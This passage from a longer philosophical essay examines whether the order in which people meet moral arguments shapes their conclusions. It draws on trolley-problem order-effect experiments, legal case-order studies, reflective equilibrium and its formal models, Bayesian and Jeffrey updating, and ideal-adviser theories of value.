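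A direct test would assign people at random to read Vinding's case for putting suffering first, Smart's case against doing so, or an unrelated text. Researchers would ask everyone the same question about trading happiness against suffering before the reading, soon after it and a year later, along with questions about cases that neither author discusses. If 14 per cent of people would reverse their answer anyway and an essay raised this to 19 per cent, each group would need about 860 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

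## Experiments on the order in which moral cases are met

Assigning people to read either Vinding or Smart would show whether each essay changes minds, but not whether the reading order matters. Researchers have studied order with much shorter material, usually a pair of cases in which someone can kill one person to save several. An order effect is a difference in judgements of the same cases caused only by the order in which people saw them.

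### Switch and Footbridge

In the standard design, everyone judges the same two cases in random order. Most of these experiments use two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing. People approve less of diverting the trolley if they have just judged Footbridge, but judging Switch first makes little difference to their view of pushing.

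Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, presented three series of dilemmas in different orders and reported that order mattered in the series made up of a single kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in the other two. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed the results case by case and found an asymmetric order effect in a second series as well. On a scale from −5 to +5, people rated diverting the trolley 2.9 on average when it came first, but 1.5 when it followed two medical cases in which saving five patients meant killing a healthy person. Ratings of the medical cases hardly changed. The evidence is modest, because the difference was only just statistically significant and Petrinovich and O'Neill had not tested for it.

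Other experiments found the same pattern. In one that Wiegmann and colleagues describe, 94 per cent of people accepted diverting the trolley when they judged that case first, and 78 per cent did when they judged it after Footbridge. Acceptance of pushing in Footbridge barely changed, at 46 per cent in one order and 48 per cent in the other.

Wiegmann and colleagues then tried to make the effect as strong as possible. Fifty people in Göttingen judged five ways of saving three railway workers at the cost of one life, ranging in small steps from pushing someone off a bridge to diverting the train. Seventeen of the 25 people who judged diverting the train first approved of it, compared with only 8 of the 25 who judged it last. The average rating for pushing was 2.16 out of 6 in both orders.

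Another 20 people judged only the diversion and gave it an average rating of 4.45. The average was 4.08 among those who judged it first and 2.68 among those who judged it last. So starting with the push moved people away from the judgement they would otherwise have made. Of the 20 people who disapproved of pushing at the start, only three approved of the diversion when they reached it.

Ord's argument against the threshold view also moves by small steps, from agony down to a pinprick. Someone who starts with agony and refuses to accept it in exchange for happiness might keep refusing all the way down, while someone who starts by accepting the pinprick might keep accepting for some of the steps up. This is speculation, since the Göttingen experiment was small and did not test trade-offs between happiness and suffering.

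### Professional philosophers

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether philosophical training reduces order effects by comparing professional philosophers with two other groups. Participants judged trolley cases, cases of moral luck (such as drunk driving that does or doesn't happen to kill someone), and cases that contrast doing harm with allowing it. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as those of the other two groups.

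Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed this up in 2015 with *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, which used conditions that should have helped the experts. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They all rated Switch and one other case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 meaning neither. For half of them the other case was Footbridge, and for the rest it was Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the trolley's path without touching them.

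| Case | Average when judged first | Average when judged second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Footbridge | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The averages combine philosophers and non-philosophers, because the order effects in the two groups did not reliably differ. The average rating of Switch changed most, from good to slightly bad. Order also affected whether people gave Switch and Footbridge the same rating. Twenty-four per cent did so when Switch came first, and 45 per cent did when it came second.

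Half of the participants were told to reflect, consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case. They had to wait fifteen seconds before answering, and typically took about twice as long as the others. The order effect was no smaller in this group, nor was it smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second, compared with 42 and 52 per cent among the other philosophers. The effect was larger among the specialists in this sample, but the comparison included only 99 of them, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

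Even the reflective participants typically spent less than two minutes on a case, whereas a philosopher writing about the trolley problem may spend months on it and move back and forth between its versions. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends the use of thought experiments in ethics against studies of this kind. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves doubt that the order of the cases would change the answers of Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on the problem. But they found no level of expertise at which the effect got smaller. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) still called the question of philosophers' expertise unsettled, because researchers had tested philosophers for only a handful of effects.

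### Whether order changes principles

People who judge Switch second have already seen Footbridge. If they rate Switch differently from people who judge it first, this shows that people respond to Footbridge. It does not show that order matters in the strict sense, which would require people's views after seeing both cases to depend on which case they saw first.

In the Göttingen experiment, the computer prevented people from changing earlier ratings. Someone who approved of diverting the trolley, then judged Footbridge and regretted her first answer, could not change it. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from people who would have agreed with each other if they could have revised their ratings.

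Questions asked after both cases avoid this problem, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked one about the doctrine of double effect. According to this doctrine, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. This would explain why pushing is worse than diverting the trolley. Classical and negative utilitarians both judge acts by their outcomes, so neither can accept the doctrine as a basic principle. A philosopher who moves from rejecting the doctrine to accepting it has therefore changed something close to a theory.

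In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch before Footbridge endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw Footbridge first. The gap was much wider when the order of the moral luck cases favoured the same kind of answer. Seventy per cent endorsed the doctrine when both pairs came in the order that encouraged people to judge the two cases in a pair differently, and 28 per cent did when both came in the opposite order. All the philosophers had seen every case before they were asked about the doctrine. Non-philosophers showed no such effect on this doctrine, perhaps because many did not connect it with the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected that philosophers had let the order of the cases influence their judgements and then chosen a principle to fit.

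The 2015 study did not replicate the result. Fifty-nine per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62 per cent when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the first result. The margin of error was narrow enough to rule out an effect of 16 points under the new conditions. But the new study dropped the moral luck cases, instructed half of the philosophers to reflect, and showed half of them Drop instead of Footbridge. Only 66 philosophers who didn't know of the earlier research were in the condition most like the original, too few to settle whether the first result was a fluke. The best evidence that order changes principles is therefore one striking result that a larger study failed to repeat.

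The 2015 study found that philosophers' principles depended on which cases they had seen. Thirty-two per cent of those who saw Drop said that harming one person face to face to help several is morally better than doing so less directly, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw Footbridge. In this kind of dependence, people's views depend on whether they have met an argument, regardless of when.

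The evidence for a pure order effect is firmer in more ordinary cases, but the effect is tiny. In *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018) had 37 people read stories such as one about a man who puts a heavy box on a shelf above a colleague. Some versions revealed what he expected to happen before what did happen, and others did the reverse. Everyone knew the whole story before choosing a punishment from 0 to 6. Characters who meant harm received an average punishment of 3.86 when their intention was revealed last and 3.74 when it was revealed earlier.

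Order can also affect judgments about abstract claims. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, found that people were more likely to call free will and determinism compatible if they read the description of free will first. This effect appeared only when the descriptions had moral significance, and Clark and colleagues attribute it to a wish to keep holding people responsible.

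### Legal cases

When courts follow precedent, the order in which cases happen to arrive could have a lasting effect on the law. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, report five studies with 1,023 participants, nearly all laypeople. Three of the studies tested the effect of judging one case before another.

In the first study, participants acted as judges. A hospital patient wanted to kill himself on the premises so that his organs could save two other people, and he and the hospital asked the court whether this would be lawful. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other. In the next two studies, participants acted as jurors and decided whether the survivors of a starving lifeboat crew were guilty of murder. In one version, the captain and mate secretly agreed to kill the apprentice, stabbed him in his sleep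 and ate him. In the other, all three drew lots, the captain lost, and the other two killed and ate him with his consent.

| Case and decision | Judged without the other case | Judged after the other case |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis: request granted | 62% | 39% |
| Depression: request granted | 21% | 9% |
| Captain loses the draw: guilty | 37% | 48% |
| Apprentice killed in his sleep: guilty | 71% | 82% |
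| The same, in a repeat study | 71% | 92% |

Judgments of the multiple sclerosis case, like those of Switch, depended on the order of presentation. A majority granted the request when they saw this case first, but a majority refused it after considering the patient with depression.

Judgments of the apprentice case moved the other way. People who had just judged the more acceptable killing judged the less acceptable one more harshly, which widened the gap between the two verdicts. In the first lifeboat study, the rise in convictions could have been due to chance, but people also rated the defence as clearly less reasonable, and the repeat study confirmed the effect. There is a hint of the same effect in the depression case, where people granted the request less often after seeing the more sympathetic patient. The rise in convictions for killing the captain could easily be due to chance.

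Troop and Lagnado suspected that the drawing of lots made people realize that the captain and mate could have chosen their victim fairly. If so, telling people about this option should have had a similar effect. When a prosecutor pointed it out, 75 per cent convicted, compared with 71 per cent of those who didn't hear it. Another study used a more vivid speech about the whaling ship Essex, whose starving survivors had drawn lots. Afterwards 37 per cent of participants mentioned a fairer way of choosing, compared with 9 per cent of those who heard a plain speech. But the conviction rates were 68 and 63 per cent, a difference well within chance. Letting people discuss the case in groups also made no difference. Perhaps people have to judge the lottery themselves before it affects them, or something else in that case was responsible.

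### Whether people are reasoning for consistency

Survey researchers knew about order effects long before anyone tested them on trolley cases. In 1948 interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let communist newspaper reporters in and let them report the news as they saw it. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published the results in *The Current Status of American Public Opinion* (1950). Only 36 per cent said yes when this question came first, but 73 per cent did when it followed a question about whether a communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters. Support for Russia admitting American reporters was about 90 per cent when that question came first and about 66 per cent when it came second.

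People probably wanted to apply the same rule to both countries. Those who had just claimed a right for American reporters found it awkward to deny it to commun​ist reporters, and some who had just refused communist reporters no longer felt able to demand entry for Americans. The survey results don't show whether they changed their minds or only wanted to look fair to the interviewer. Question order remained poorly understood for decades, and Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, called it probably the least developed and most problematic aspect of survey research.

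The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell think something similar happens in the trolley experiments. On their account, people notice that they have judged two cases differently although they see no morally relevant difference between them. They dislike the inconsistency, so they revise whichever judgement is harder to defend. Kumar and Campbell call this consistency reasoning and cite order effects as evidence that it changes moral opinions. They also think it helps explain moral progress, such as the decline of racism.

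Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, object that none of the experiments Kumar and Campbell cite was designed to study consistency reasoning, and that other explanations fit the results at least as well. One is that people treat an earlier case as new evidence, and that some cases provide more evidence than others. This would fit the finding by Horne and colleagues that judging the transplant case lowered agreement with a principle about saving the most lives. Another is that Footbridge draws attention to the causal path from the act to the victim's death, which people then also notice in Switch. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest a third, that people look for a justification when they forbid something but seldom when they permit it. Someone who has just condemned pushing on the grounds that one must not kill the innocent can apply that rule to Switch, while someone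 who has just approved of diverting the trolley may have no rule to carry over.

The asymmetry is not enough to decide between these accounts. Troop and Lagnado treat it as evidence against the consistency account, arguing that people trying to be consistent should adjust both judgements. But Kumar and Campbell expect people to revise the less defensible judgement. On that view, if most people are surer that pushing is wrong than that diverting the trolley is right, their judgements of Switch will change more.

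When two descriptions plainly amount to the same thing, the order in which people see them affects their judgements of both. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also gave people a choice between saving some disaster victims for certain and gambling on saving all of them. Among philosophers seeing such a choice for the first time, 79 per cent preferred the gamble when the wording was about deaths, and 32 per cent when it was about lives saved. Among people who had just answered a similar question with the opposite wording, preferences under both wordings were closer to an even split, as we would expect if some of them noticed the similarity and tried to answer alike.

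The lifeboat cases are harder to explain by consistency reasoning, because the verdicts moved apart. People may have seen a relevant difference between the cases and so had no reason to treat them alike. That would explain why the verdicts did not converge, but not why people became harsher. At least some order effects must therefore involve something other than consistency reasoning.

If people are reasoning for consistency, the shift should occur mainly among those who think the two cases are alike in every way that matters. Asking participants whether they think so would help to separate the accounts. The existing evidence is indirect. The Göttingen experiment, with its small steps between cases, produced an unusually large effect, but it also differed from earlier experiments in other ways. In the first lifeboat study, 16 per cent of people who gave the same verdict in both cases agreed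 that the law should treat similar cases the same, compared with 5 per cent of those who gave different verdicts. However, those who agreed may have endorsed the principle only because it suited the verdicts they had just given.

Rehren and Blunden also argue that the effects are too small to explain how people come to reject slavery or accept gay marriage. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study, seeing Footbridge first changed the average rating of Switch by only half a point on a seven-point scale. This argument is weaker, because order turned a majority for diverting the train into a majority against it in Göttingen, and also reversed the majority view of the request by the patient with multiple sclerosis. Their stronger points are that trolley cases may tell us little about other moral questions, and that nobody had measured whether the changes last. Small changes could add up if people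 reasoned about an issue often and each change persisted, but Rehren and Blunden knew of no studies that could show whether this happens.

The order of cases would still be a problem even if consistency reasoning explained every result. It is consistent to condemn both trolley cases or to approve of both, so a person who cares only about treating them alike could settle on either view, depending on which judgement they made first and how firmly they held it.

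### From cases to whole theories

None of these experiments gave participants the full arguments for two rival ethical theories in random order and then followed the participants for months. Lyu and colleagues followed participants for two weeks, but each participant discussed the dilemmas with a chatbot that defended only one kind of theory.

Researchers could adapt the test of Vinding's and Smart's essays by giving everyone both texts and randomizing which one each person reads first. To measure the effect of order, they would compare the two groups' answers once everyone had read both texts, and again several months later.

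Suppose 45 per cent of one group and 55 per cent of the other approved of some imagined future after reading both texts. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, and more to allow for dropouts. If the gap closed within months, the order would have affected people's views only temporarily. If the gap remained, that would be evidence of path-dependence, at least over that period.

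Experimenters could also ask half of each group to reread both texts before the last round of questions. In the invented example, the order in which Ines first read the two arguments stopped mattering after she had gone back and forth between them a few times. If the same happened with real readers, anyone recording their values could remove much of the effect of order by having them reread the arguments before answering.

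## Why careful reasoning can end in different places

People in the order experiments answered within minutes. Philosophers use a slower method called reflective equilibrium, in which they repeatedly reconsider their answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. If two people can follow it carefully from the same starting point and still reach different views, haste can't be the only cause of path-dependence.

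### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his account, we adjust both our principles and our judgements to fit each other.

Ines would start with her considered judgements, which exclude any she made hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when she stood to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that would lead her to these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she changes one of them and checks for new conflicts. She continues until everything fits. Rawls counts the injustice of religious intolerance and racial discrimination among the "provisional fixed points" that a theory of justice has to match, but allows that we might revise even these.

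The method doesn't specify whether to revise a judgement or a theory when the two conflict. In the book's revised edition, Rawls (1999) notes that people are especially likely to give up a judgement if they find an explanation that undermines their confidence in it. Ord's suggestion that we fail to grasp large numbers would be such an explanation for Ines's belief that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. If she doesn't accept that explanation, she may keep the belief and change her theory.

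Rawls distinguishes two versions of the method, now known as narrow and wide. In the narrow version, Ines considers only principles that already match her judgements closely, and ends with a tidier form of her earlier views. In the wide version, she considers every principle she might plausibly accept and all the relevant arguments, and her views may change radically. Nobody could finish this, so Rawls compares his own theory with a few familiar ones. He asks whether a wide equilibrium exists, whether there is only one, and whether anyone could reach it. He suggests that our first judgements or "the course of reflection itself" might affect where we end up, but thinks it would be useless to speculate further.

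Philosophers also disagree about how much a person's first judgements should count later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Catherine Elgin, who thinks we should not give up these judgements without a reason, with Michael DePaul, who allows for a conversion in which a person abandons most of them.

They also disagree about what counts as a fit. Eggleston (2010) argues in *Practical Equilibrium* that a theory can fit an intuition either by implying it or by approving of people having it. For example, utilitarianism may imply that a surgeon should kill one patient to save five in some rare case, but also that it is good for surgeons to find the idea horrifying. More theories pass Eggleston's test than Rawls's, so Ines would have to rely more on other considerations to choose between them.

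### A formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer model. A topic consists of a fixed list of sentences and their negations, linked by a fixed set of valid arguments. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a consistent set of principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures:

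- **Account** = 1 − (d/n)², where n is the number of sentences, not counting negations. To find d, add 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every sentence that it implies but on which she has no view.
- **Systematicity** = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences in the theory's content.
- **Faithfulness** = 1 − (l/n)², where l is the number of her *starting* commitments that she no longer holds.

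The overall score is a weighted average. Beisbart and colleagues weight account at 0.35, systematicity at 0.55 and faithfulness at 0.10 in their main examples.

The person first keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score. Then she keeps that theory and picks the commitments with the highest score. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. The process always stops eventually, because every change raises the score and there are only finitely many combinations. In a comment on *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, a reader suggested that someone's moral views might wander chaotically forever while revisiting the same arguments. This can't happen in the model, but only because the way it scores combinations and its list of arguments never change.

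Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with seven sentences. The first, s1, implies s3, s4, s5 and the negation of s6. The second, s2, implies s5, s6, s7 and the negation of s4. We can think of s1 and s2 as rival moral principles and of the others as judgements about cases. In one example, the person starts by accepting all five judgements:

| Sentence | At the start | Equilibrium based on s1 | Equilibrium based on s2 |
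|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | No view | Accepts | Rejects |
| s2 | No view | Rejects | Accepts |
| s3 | Accepts | Accepts | No view |
| s4 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| s5 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| s6 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| s7 | Accepts | No view | Accepts |

Both equilibria score 0.992, and no other combination scores higher. At the first step, two theories are tied for the best score, one containing s1 and the other s2. The program chooses between them at random, and the person ends up with whichever principle it picked. Two people with the same judgements, arguments and standards can therefore come to disagree on four of the seven sentences, even though neither made a mistake.

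### How much the starting point matters

A single starting judgement can decide the outcome. If the person begins by rejecting s6 instead of accepting it, the tie disappears and the equilibrium based on s1 scores highest. But different starting points can also lead to the same equilibrium. Beisbart and colleagues tried four sets of starting commitments, one of them inconsistent. Three led to the equilibrium based on s1, and the fourth, shown in the table, could lead there too. The large weight on systematicity helps to explain this, since few theories have both a single principle and many implications.

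They also ran the model from 500 random starting points. In 95 per cent of cases, the process ended at a combination with the highest possible score for that starting point. When they varied the weights instead, the figure was 88 per cent. In the remaining cases, a better combination existed, but the person could reach it only by changing her theory and her commitments at the same time.

Later work gives reasons not to rely much on these percentages. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) tested the original model and three variants. The results depended so heavily on details such as the number of sentences and the weights that they supported no general conclusion about how well the variants perform. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) used a different model, in which every individual was guaranteed to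 reach an equilibrium. The community seldom converged on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how people deliberated.

Beisbart and colleagues give the person every argument at the start, so their simulations can't test whether the order of arguments matters. But their formulas show what would happen if she learned about the two principles one at a time. Suppose she starts with the commitments in the table, against which s1 and s2 each have an account score of 0.86. If she hears only about s1 first, she adopts it and adjusts her judgements to match. When she then hears about s2, the account score is almost 1 for s1 but only 0.57 for s2, so she keeps s1. If she had heard about s2 first, she would have kept s2.

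The order in which she hears about s1 and s2 can even leave her with the worse theory. If she starts by rejecting s6, the best equilibrium is based on s1 and scores 0.998. But if she hears about s2 first, she adopts it, keeps it after hearing about s1, and ends with a score of 0.985. She still gives some weight to her starting commitments, but not enough to make her switch to s1.

### When order makes no difference

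Some ways of reasoning give the same result whatever order the information arrives in. A Bayesian, for example, treats beliefs as probabilities. When she learns that A is true, she replaces the probability of each claim H with its probability given A, written P(H | A). If she then learns B, she ends with P(H | A and B). If she had learned B first, she would have ended with P(H | B and A), which is the same number.

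This holds even if the first thing Ines learns changes how much the second matters. Suppose two essays rely on the same thought experiment. Either alone would triple her odds on some claim, but both together would only quadruple them. Whichever she reads first multiplies her odds by 3, and the other then multiplies them by 4/3.

The starting point still matters. If the two essays quadruple everyone's odds, someone who starts at 50 per cent ends at 80, and someone who starts at 10 per cent ends at about 31. It is also unclear how far this applies to moral arguments. An ideal Bayesian is already certain of every logical truth, so she would never need a proof that P, Q and R conflict. Ines needs one, and the standard theory offers little guidance on how she should respond to it.

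Ines may also read something that changes her confidence without making her certain of anything. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If an experience changes her probability for E to y, her new probability for any other claim H should be

P(H | E) × y + P(H | not E) × (1 − y).

Suppose E is the claim that our horror at the idea that torture could be outweighed comes from a failure to grasp large numbers. Ines starts out 50 per cent confident in E. One essay raises her confidence to 80 per cent, and a second lowers it to 40. If we reverse the two figures, her confidence drops to 40 first and ends at 80. Jeffrey's rule therefore seems to make the order matter, because the last input sets her final confidence.

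Marc Lange argued in 2000 that this is not a defect, and *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (Cassell 2019) revisits his argument. Reversing the order of the figures is not the same as reversing the order of the experiences. In the first sequence, the second essay takes Ines from odds of 4 to 1 in favour of E to odds of 2 to 3, so it divides her odds by 6. If she had read this essay first, it would have taken her from even odds to 1 to 6, or about 14 per cent. The other essay multiplies her odds by 4, so it would then have brought her to 4 to 6, which is 40 per cent again. To finish at 80 per cent, she would have had to find the other essay more persuasive than she did in the first sequence.

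An experience's Bayes factor is the number by which it multiplies the odds of a claim. If we describe each input to Jeffrey's rule by its Bayes factor instead of by the probability it leads to, the order of the inputs never matters, even when they concern different claims, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. For example, a factor of 4 for E quadruples the probability of every possibility in which E is true, and we then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1.

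Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, apply a similar idea to other people's opinions. Suppose you think something is 40 per cent likely and read a columnist who puts it at 80 per cent. You could split the difference and move to 60 per cent, or multiply your odds by the columnist's, which gives about 73 per cent. They show that, under some neutral assumptions, only multiplying guarantees that Jeffrey's rule gives the same final result whichever opinion you encounter first.

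Splitting the difference fails when a second columnist says 20 per cent, because the result depends on which column you read first. Starting at 40 per cent, you go to 60 and then 40 if you read the 80 per cent column first, but to 30 and then 55 if you read the 20 per cent column first. Ines's halfway moves in the first invented example depended on order for the same reason. Multiplying the odds brings you back to 40 in either order, but it counts a report twice if both columnists got their opinion from it.

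### Revising beliefs one at a time

Researchers in logic and computer science study a similar problem, called iterated belief revision, without using probabilities. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) represents a person's state of belief as a ranking of possible situations from most to least believed. In the paper's example, someone ranks four situations involving the weather and a restaurant: sunny and open, cloudy and open, sunny and closed, cloudy and closed. She then sees clouds and cannot load the restaurant's website, which suggests that it is cloudy and that the restaurant is closed.

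Under one well-known rule, she moves the most believed situation that fits the new information to the top and leaves the order of the rest unchanged. Seeing the clouds moves "cloudy and open" to the top. Reading the website then moves "sunny and closed" above it, so she ends up believing that it is sunny, although she has just seen clouds. If she reads the website first, she ends up believing that it is cloudy and the restaurant is open.

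Under another rule, she moves every situation that fits the new information above every situation that doesn't. She then concludes that it is cloudy and the restaurant is closed, whichever she learns first. But the order still affects which situation ranks second. If she saw the clouds first, it is "sunny and closed", and if she tried the website first, it is "cloudy and open". If she now learns that the restaurant never closes on cloudy days, she has to give up her first choice, and what she believes next depends on the order, which had not affected her conclusion until then. Two people can likewise hold the same moral view today and respond differently to the next argument because they reached that view by different routes.

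Booth and Chandler report in *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision* that, after decades of research, specialists remain split on how to handle sequences of belief changes. McPherson argues in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium* that formal rules which avoid path-dependence typically have other objectionable features. *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* extends existing rules so that several pieces of information can be taken in at once. This removes the order within a batch, but order can still matter between batches, as when someone reads one book this year and another next year.

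### Two arguments and three claims

A small calculation shows how the order of arguments could decide between classical and negative utilitarianism. Ines knows that P, Q and R cannot all be true, so she gives up the one she finds weakest. At first she gives P and Q a weight of 5 each and R a weight of 10. Argument *a* adds 2 to P, and argument *b* adds 3 to Q. After each argument, she compares the weights again and drops the claim with the lowest.

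If dropped claims keep their weight, the order makes no difference. After *a*, the weights of P and Q are 7 and 5, so she drops Q. Then *b* raises Q to 8, so she accepts Q again and drops P instead. If *b* comes first, it raises Q to 8 and she drops P. Then *a* raises P only to 7, so P stays dropped. She ends with Q and R in both orders.

Now suppose that a claim loses half its weight when she drops it. If *a* comes first, she drops Q, and its weight falls from 5 to 2.5. Argument *b* then raises it only to 5.5, less than P's 7, so she ends with P and R and can be a classical utilitarian. If *b* comes first, she drops P, and its weight falls to 2.5. Argument *a* then raises it only to 4.5, less than Q's 8, so she ends with Q and R, which together require a cap on the value of happiness or an absolute negative view.

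The order still matters when a dropped claim loses less than half its weight, as long as it loses more than a fifth. If the claim keeps a fraction f of its weight, Q returns to 5f + 3 after *a* and then *b*, and overtakes P only if f is more than 0.8.

Two other changes have the same effect even if dropped claims keep their full weight. Ines may give less credit to an argument for a claim she has already rejected, or she may stop after the first argument. The table shows the final weights of P and Q in each case, with R at 10 throughout.

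| How Ines reasons | *a*, then *b* | *b*, then *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped claims keep their weight | P 7, Q 8: drops P | P 7, Q 8: drops P |
| Dropped claims lose half their weight | P 7, Q 5.5: drops Q | P 4.5, Q 8: drops P |
| Arguments for a dropped claim count half | P 7, Q 6.5: drops Q | P 6, Q 8: drops P |
| She stops after the first argument | P 7, Q 5: drops Q | P 5, Q 8: drops P |

### Which of these are mistakes

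Halving a claim's weight because it lost a comparison is usually a mistake. Ines dropped Q because P had more support at the time, and she had already counted that support by raising P to 7. If she also lowers Q, she counts the same argument twice. Lowering Q would make sense if she had learned something that discredited it, such as that she believed it only because of a frightening film. But that would be a third argument, and it should lower Q by the same amount whether or not she had already dropped it.

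DePaul might object that this gives too much authority to the person Ines used to be. Someone who has left a racist upbringing behind has no reason to keep giving weight to what they were taught. That seems right, but such a person can usually explain what was wrong with the old beliefs. If Q feels less compelling to Ines only because she has spent a year without it, she has no such explanation.

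Beisbart and colleagues measure faithfulness against a person's starting commitments, so a judgement she has dropped still counts in its own favour. This can help her recover from an unlucky early choice, but it also helps preserve differences between people who started with different judgements. Beisbart and colleagues note that how conservative the method is depends on the weight given to faithfulness, and they leave open how to set that weight.

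Judging a new argument by what one already accepts can be sound. The Bayesian with two overlapping essays does this and reaches the same conclusion in either order, because she gives the essays the right total weight. Ines goes wrong if she judges *b* in the light of *a* but never reconsiders *a* in the light of *b*. The person who learned about s1 before s2 made this mistake when she compared s2 with judgements she had already changed to suit s1. She could have avoided it by comparing both principles with her original judgements.

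Ines has little reason to let the latest moral argument she read override earlier ones, since when she read an essay is no evidence of its quality. This differs from weather reports, where a later one can override an earlier one because the weather may have changed.

Stopping early need not be an error either, because thinking takes time she needs for other things. McPherson compares the ideal of considering every argument to playing chess by examining every possible continuation. A perfect player could do it, but an ordinary player who tried would play much worse than usual. She would be mistaken, though, to stop after *a* and assume that *b* could not have changed the result.

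When two people reach different equilibria, T. M. Scanlon recommends looking for the point where they diverged and asking whether one of them made a better decision there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who know about order effects can try to compensate for them. Looking back could reveal a claim that lost weight for no reason or an argument that someone never reconsidered. But in the example with seven sentences and a tie, the two people would find only that they had diverged at a random choice. Scanlon accepts that two conflicting views may sometimes be equally justified.

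An exact tie may be rare, but Ines doesn't know her weights exactly. Even after she corrects every mistake, Q outweighs P by only 8 to 7. If her confidence in each claim varies by a point from week to week, she could go through both arguments carefully and drop P one week and Q another.

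## Whether idealized values are the same on every path

If an independent fact settles whether P or Q is false, Ines's switching between them only makes that fact harder to find. But according to an influential family of theories, a person's true values are whatever she would hold if she had the facts and had thought well about them. On these theories, Ines has a single set of true values only if every good way of learning and thinking would lead her to it.

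### The ideal adviser

People sometimes want things that would be bad for them. In an example from the philosopher David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. People also fail to want things they would enjoy, such as a fruit they have never tasted. Many philosophers have therefore looked to what a person would want if she were well informed.

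Richard Brandt proposed a test of this kind, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, and the desires that survive count as rational. But someone who knew everything relevant might be so different from Ines that their desires would not suit her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines a labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving complicated theorems, which gives the actual labourer no reason to start proving them. Peter Railton's version avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. On this view, what is good for Ines is what her informed self would want her to want, given her actual situation.

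Brandt and Railton described what is good for a person. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith applied a similar test to reasons for action, including moral ones. He held that what a person has reason to do depends on what she would desire if she knew the relevant facts, imagined her options vividly and made her desires coherent. He also claimed that everyone who met these conditions would have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances, and he thought that if they would not, nobody has any reasons for action.

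Agreement among actual people would not be enough for this. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024) explains that everyone alive might want only pleasure, but a different population might agree on something else, and morality would then depend on who happened to exist. Smith therefore needed every possible rational being to converge. If they would, good reasoning would eventually lead Ines to the same values whichever arguments she met first, though some might delay her.

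### What people would have to agree on

*Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) credits Smith with a good answer to the objection that rational people need not share tastes, such as a preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla. Smith treats a person's tastes as part of her circumstances, so everyone can agree that someone who prefers chocolate has a reason to choose it.

But not all preferences are tastes. Sobel borrows an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. Gibbard also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to enjoy it. Sobel calls the second kind of preference an ideal, and argues that Smith needs everyone to share the same ideals and to agree on which preferences are only tastes. Ines could treat her N-ratio as a taste and happily let her future self act on a different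 ratio. Or she could treat it as an ideal and want suffering to keep its extra weight even if she stops caring about it.

Smith's claim also depends on how specific the agreement has to be. Sobel notes that all rational people might want to live a good life, but this would not amount to moral agreement. Vinding and Ord already agree that suffering is bad. For Ines, the important question is whether they would also agree on how much happiness, if any, makes up for it.

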